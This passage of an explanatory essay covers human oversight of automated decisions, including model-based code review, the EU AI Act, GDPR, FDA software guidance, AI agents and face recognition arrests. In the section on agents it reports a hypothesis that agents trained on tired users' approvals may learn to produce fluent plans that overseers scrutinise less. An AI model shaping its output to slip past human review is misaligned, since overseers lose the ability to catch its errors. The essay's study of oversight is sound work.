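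Several remedies that seem sensible for people did not work reliably on the models. In a small preliminary test, a model judged 10 of 30 pairs of functions correctly by itself, but only five or six when it had to use a checklist, because it declared more of the code safe. When the researchers instead asked it to reconsider its verdicts, it changed seven, and five of those changes wrongly marked sound code as unsafe. In the main study, the instruction to treat assurances as claims to verify did best at first but failed when Liu and Gao repeated the test on new code.

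A separate checking step did better. The model first compared each note with the code, then judged the code with the refuted notes marked. This raised accuracy by 12 points when the notes contained false assurances and did not lower it when the notes were true, so the gain did not come from rejecting everything. For a second model, the gain was half as large and could have been due to chance.

The model could take this step because it had the code itself to compare with the notes. A second model checking the prescribing program would likewise need the patient's letter. If it received only the program's statement that no allergy was on record, it might approve the penicillin as readily as the doctor did.

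## Whether rules that require human oversight work

Hospitals and software companies can choose among these remedies, but some laws require them to have an operator. In the United States alone, more than forty government policies require a person to oversee or take part in decisions that use algorithms, according to *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023). Such a rule can fail because an organisation ignores it, or because the organisation complies and still lets the machine's errors through.

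### The AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). These systems include AI for hiring, policing and education, and AI in some regulated products. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Developers must also enable overseers "to remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the output, which the article calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that the Act is the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias, and it mentions no other.

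A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A hospital that allowed its doctor four minutes for each patient might breach this requirement, though the Act sets no minimum time.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them in July 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The law's preamble, in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), states that technical standards and national arrangements for assessing compliance were late.

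The Omnibus left the wording of Article 14 alone but weakened a related duty. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to support staff in learning about it, but need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Wrong AI advice misled the doctors in Qazi's study even after 20 hours of training, so the stricter duty might not have prevented much overreliance.

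### Decisions that lean on a score

Article 22 of an older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that another law authorises.

The word "solely" seems to let organizations avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that scores people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the scores and the banks made the decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to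 refuse a loan.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a decision can count as automated even when the bank employee had real power to depart from the score. They conclude that a company could satisfy the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

The ruling usefully considers how people use a score, not only their formal authority. But how often employees follow the score does not show how closely they looked at the file. A bank that wanted to prove its staff were making the decisions could encourage them to depart from the score more often, and some of those departures would replace right answers with wrong ones.

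### Software that escapes regulation

American medical law gives developers a reason to keep the doctor in charge, at least formally. Under *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from the FDA, which regulates medical devices, a program for health professionals does not count as a device if it meets four criteria. Innolitics' transcript of the guidance, *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), includes them in full. The program must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from ordinary medical information, and must support the professional's judgement without replacing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the program.

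The FDA discusses automation bias under the last of these criteria. It says the bias can cause commission and omission errors and gets worse in emergencies, when there is little time to consider other information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore cannot qualify. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* points out that the 2026 revision removed automation bias from the test of whether software merely supports a professional, which lets more products escape regulation. Automation bias is still part of the test of whether the professional can review the recommendation.

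Experiments only partly support the FDA's concern about time pressure. Neither the pathologists Rosbach tested nor the participants Shaw and Nave tested followed wrong advice noticeably more often when rushed, but rushing did make their answers worse in other ways.

The FDA might well leave the hospital's prescribing program unregulated. It does not intend to regulate some kinds of software, and one of its examples is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. In the same guidance, the FDA recommends that software alert the user to missing or corrupted data. A program designed this way would warn the doctor that it could not read the other hospital's letter, which would probably help the patient more than a general warning about automation bias.

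However, the guidance mainly concerns what the developer intends the software to make possible. It says that some developers may need to do usability testing, but it does not generally ask for evidence that doctors review the recommendations in practice. The hospital's four-minute appointments would probably not affect the program's status. The FDA would then leave it to the doctor to catch the program's errors, and nobody would have to find out how many she catches.

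### Adding a person without defining the job

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people are largely unable to provide the oversight the policies require. He also argued that the policies can make matters worse, because an agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person who is supposed to correct it. He proposed requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public or its representatives decide whether to allow the algorithm.

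"Unable" is too strong a word for human overseers in general. Doctors in the mock intensive-care ward stopped most unsafe recommendations, although Anthropic's testers let most dangerous commands through. The difference supports Green's proposal, because an agency can't know in advance whether its own staff would perform more like the doctors or the testers.

Crootof and colleagues describe the "MABA-MABA trap", named after a common nickname for lists like the one Fitts and his colleagues drew up in 1951, short for "men are better at, machines are better at". Policymakers fall into the trap when they see that an algorithm is bad at something, such as handling unusual circumstances, add a person who is good at it, and assume the pair will have the strengths of both. Vaccaro's pooled experiments are evidence against that assumption, because people and AI together did worse on average than the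 better of the two alone.

Human control can even be more dangerous than automation. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 jets on American aircraft carriers. The navy tells pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because a computer sets the correct angle and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The pilot still monitors the launch and remains responsible for the aircraft. A law that required the pilot to steer would introduce mistaken corrections into a process where the computer makes very few errors.

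Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to regulate the whole arrangement, including the technology, the person's working conditions and the organisation. They point to railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as fields where regulators have had some success doing this. They use the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of what not to do.

### Proving that someone was aware

The AI Act's duty to keep overseers "aware" of automation bias would be difficult to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that developers will treat printing a warning as enough. They argue that it should not be, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. To enforce that standard, a regulator would need some way to show that a warning had not worked.

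One bad decision would rarely prove that the doctor relied too much on the system, because she might have made the same mistake alone. Investigators would need a pattern across many decisions, or an experiment that recreated her working conditions. Laux and Ruschemeier think such an experiment would usually cost too much. They expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine her working conditions and records such as the time she spent on each decision.

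Responsibility is also divided awkwardly. The developer controls the screen and the instructions, and the hospital controls the workload and the training, but the article on awareness of automation bias names only the developer. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the hospital's duty to provide competent, trained staff can be read to include this awareness, but no court has yet had to decide.

Even perfect enforcement might achieve little, since a warning alone did not protect most of Bahner's students. A developer trying to satisfy the duty could also make overseers so suspicious that they reject good output. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore want the Act's technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, including algorithm aversion. In 2025, they thought legislators were unlikely to amend the Act soon. Legislators amended it in 2026 but did not revise Article 14.

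### Agents that wear out their overseers

A rule can also require oversight of a product whose design makes oversight difficult. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this is now true of AI agents. The user has to pursue her own goal while approving the agent's actions, following its plan and foreseeing the consequences. The agent produces text faster than she can read it and keeps interrupting her for permission, until she stops paying attention to what she approves. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that users need to review how agents worked as well as the result, because agents can produce the right output for the wrong reasons.

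Mitchell and colleagues also worry about developers treating approvals as evidence that the agent did well. A tired user tends to approve plans that are fluent and easy to skim. If developers train the agent on her approvals, it may learn to produce more of these plans, which users would scrutinize even less. The approval rate would then rise as the catch rate fell, and developers could mistake this for progress.

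They present this loop as a possibility and ran no experiment to test it. They claim more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer". The evidence is better for lost attention than for lost skill. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session, whereas the colonoscopy studies have conflicting results on whether doctors got worse at all.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as they happen. People could still adapt despite this difference. Compared with new users, experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent approved fewer steps individually but interrupted it more often, which may be a sensible way to supervise it.

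The argument is a reason for lawmakers not to require approval of every action. Mitchell and colleagues recommend setting firm limits on what an agent may do without permission, so that it interrupts the user only for decisions that need her judgement. They also suggest letting her review related changes together.

### What a person can do besides catch errors

Defenders of oversight rules can accept most of this and still want a person involved. A patient might tell her doctor that she came out in a rash the last time she took penicillin, a reaction that isn't in her records. Even a doctor who is poor at spotting the program's mistakes on screen can use that information. A test in which every error could be detected from the record would not measure this benefit.

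A person can also hear appeals, and a reviewer who catches few errors can still be useful in that role. For example, a bank's scoring program might be wrong in 2% of cases, and an employee might correct 30% of its errors but change 2% of its right answers to wrong ones.

| | Program's errors | Errors she corrects | Errors she adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews all 10,000 applications | 200 | 60 | 196 |
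| Hears 100 appeals, 30 of them justified | 30 | 9 | 1 or 2 |

The same reviewer can do more good hearing appeals than reviewing every decision, which can do harm, because a larger share of appealed decisions are wrong. Applicants may also bring evidence the program never had, such as proof that a debt belongs to someone else with the same name, which should help her catch more of the errors. The GDPR already provides for this in part, since people can demand human intervention and contest a decision when a company relies on the exception for contracts or consent. But many people never learn that a decision about them was wrong, and applicants have no reason to appeal when a bank grants a loan it should have refused.

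Somebody also has to be accountable for the decision, and Crootof and colleagues list this among the purposes a person in the loop can serve, along with justifying decisions, protecting the dignity of the people affected and slowing the process down. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the AI Act may have singled out automation bias because its drafters valued human autonomy enough to tolerate some human error.

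These purposes do not excuse a useless check. Holding the operator responsible when she has little control makes her a moral crumple zone. Article 14's stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a low catch rate counts against it by that standard. These purposes also justify a right of appeal better than they justify a compulsory signature on every case. Crootof and colleagues ask lawmakers to state which role they want the person to play. Someone who hears appeals needs time and the power to reverse a decision, while someone who catches errors needs information that the machine lacks.

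### "An investigative lead only"

Police use of face recognition tests a simple oversight rule. The software compares a picture of a suspect, often from a security camera, with a large collection of photographs and returns the closest matches. Many American police departments tell officers to treat a match only as a lead and to find other evidence before arresting anyone.

In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. The Michigan State Police had run a facial recognition search on a still from the shop's camera, which returned an old driving-licence photograph of Williams. They described the match in their report as "an investigative lead only" and warned that it was not probable cause for an arrest. The Detroit police then put his photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor, who had watched the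 video but had not witnessed the theft in person. She picked Williams. He spent about 30 hours in custody, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

The detectives had the rule and did look for more evidence, but the evidence they found was not independent of the match. The software had selected Williams because he looked like the man in the video, so someone comparing photographs with the same video was likely to select him too. A person looking for the best likeness would pick him much more often than the one time in six expected from random guessing, whether or not he was guilty. Treating her choice as confirmation counted the same resemblance twice, an error known as correlation neglect.

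Detroit police made a similar mistake in February 2023, when they arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking. A facial recognition search had produced her photograph, and the victim had picked it from a line-up. She was eight months pregnant, and nobody had described the suspect as pregnant. The police chief blamed poor investigative work rather than the software.

The problem extended beyond Detroit. The Washington Post examined detailed records from 23 police departments and reported in January 2025 that 15 had arrested people identified by software without having independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against the department's own policy. The newspaper knew of at least eight wrongful arrests.

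These cases show that telling officers a match is not proof does not reliably stop them from treating it as proof. The cases can't be used to estimate how often officers are misled, because they leave out the wrong matches that officers investigated and discarded.

When Detroit settled a lawsuit by Williams in 2024, it agreed to more specific rules. Its police may not arrest someone based only on a match, or on a match and a line-up that followed directly from it. They need independent evidence before they hold such a line-up. The city also agreed to audit earlier cases. These rules define what counts as a check, so a supervisor or a judge can see whether officers made one. It will be hard to tell whether the rules prevent wrongful arrests, because Detroit had only three known cases, and a few years without another could be luck.

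The AI Act addresses the same danger differently, by requiring at least two competent people to verify a remote biometric identification separately before anyone acts on it. This protects less than independent evidence would, because two people comparing the same pair of faces may both mistake a resemblance for a match. National or EU law can also exempt police and border authorities where the requirement is considered disproportionate, so it may not cover police arrests like these.

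### Evidence a regulator could demand

A regulator could ask for evidence that human oversight works, as well as for procedures. Laux and Ruschemeier say that the "gold standard" would be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, though they doubt that legislators will want to impose the cost on every high-risk system. The most direct test would be to insert deliberate errors into ordinary work and measure what share the operators catch.

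Regulators should not set a fixed minimum for the share of a program's errors that reviewers must catch, because a catch rate that makes review worthwhile with one program can be too low with a more accurate one. To judge whether review prevents more harm than it causes, a regulator also needs to know how often the program is wrong and how often reviewers override it when it is right.

A developer can test a design before selling it, but the hospital would have to repeat the test under its own workload.

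Routine records could supplement these tests at little expense. If doctors typically approve a suggestion in three seconds, they are not opening letters first, although a longer time would not prove that they had read anything. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, and whether people stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. They warn that employers could use this workplace surveillance for other purposes, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without checking any better. For example, a doctor who knows that the hospital times her reviews can leave the screen open while she does something else. Having someone re-examine a random sample of her past decisions would be harder to game.

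Some decisions have no agreed right answer to test against. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring program whose developer promises that it will select minority groups at no less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. The program invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. By the developer's standard, the overseer should object. But one more invitation to a woman would have made the rates equal, and the employer might reasonably consider the selection fair. The regulator cannot calculate how often overseers catch unfair selections until somebody decides which selections are errors. It could still test whether the overseer notices when the program overlooks a qualification plainly stated in an application.
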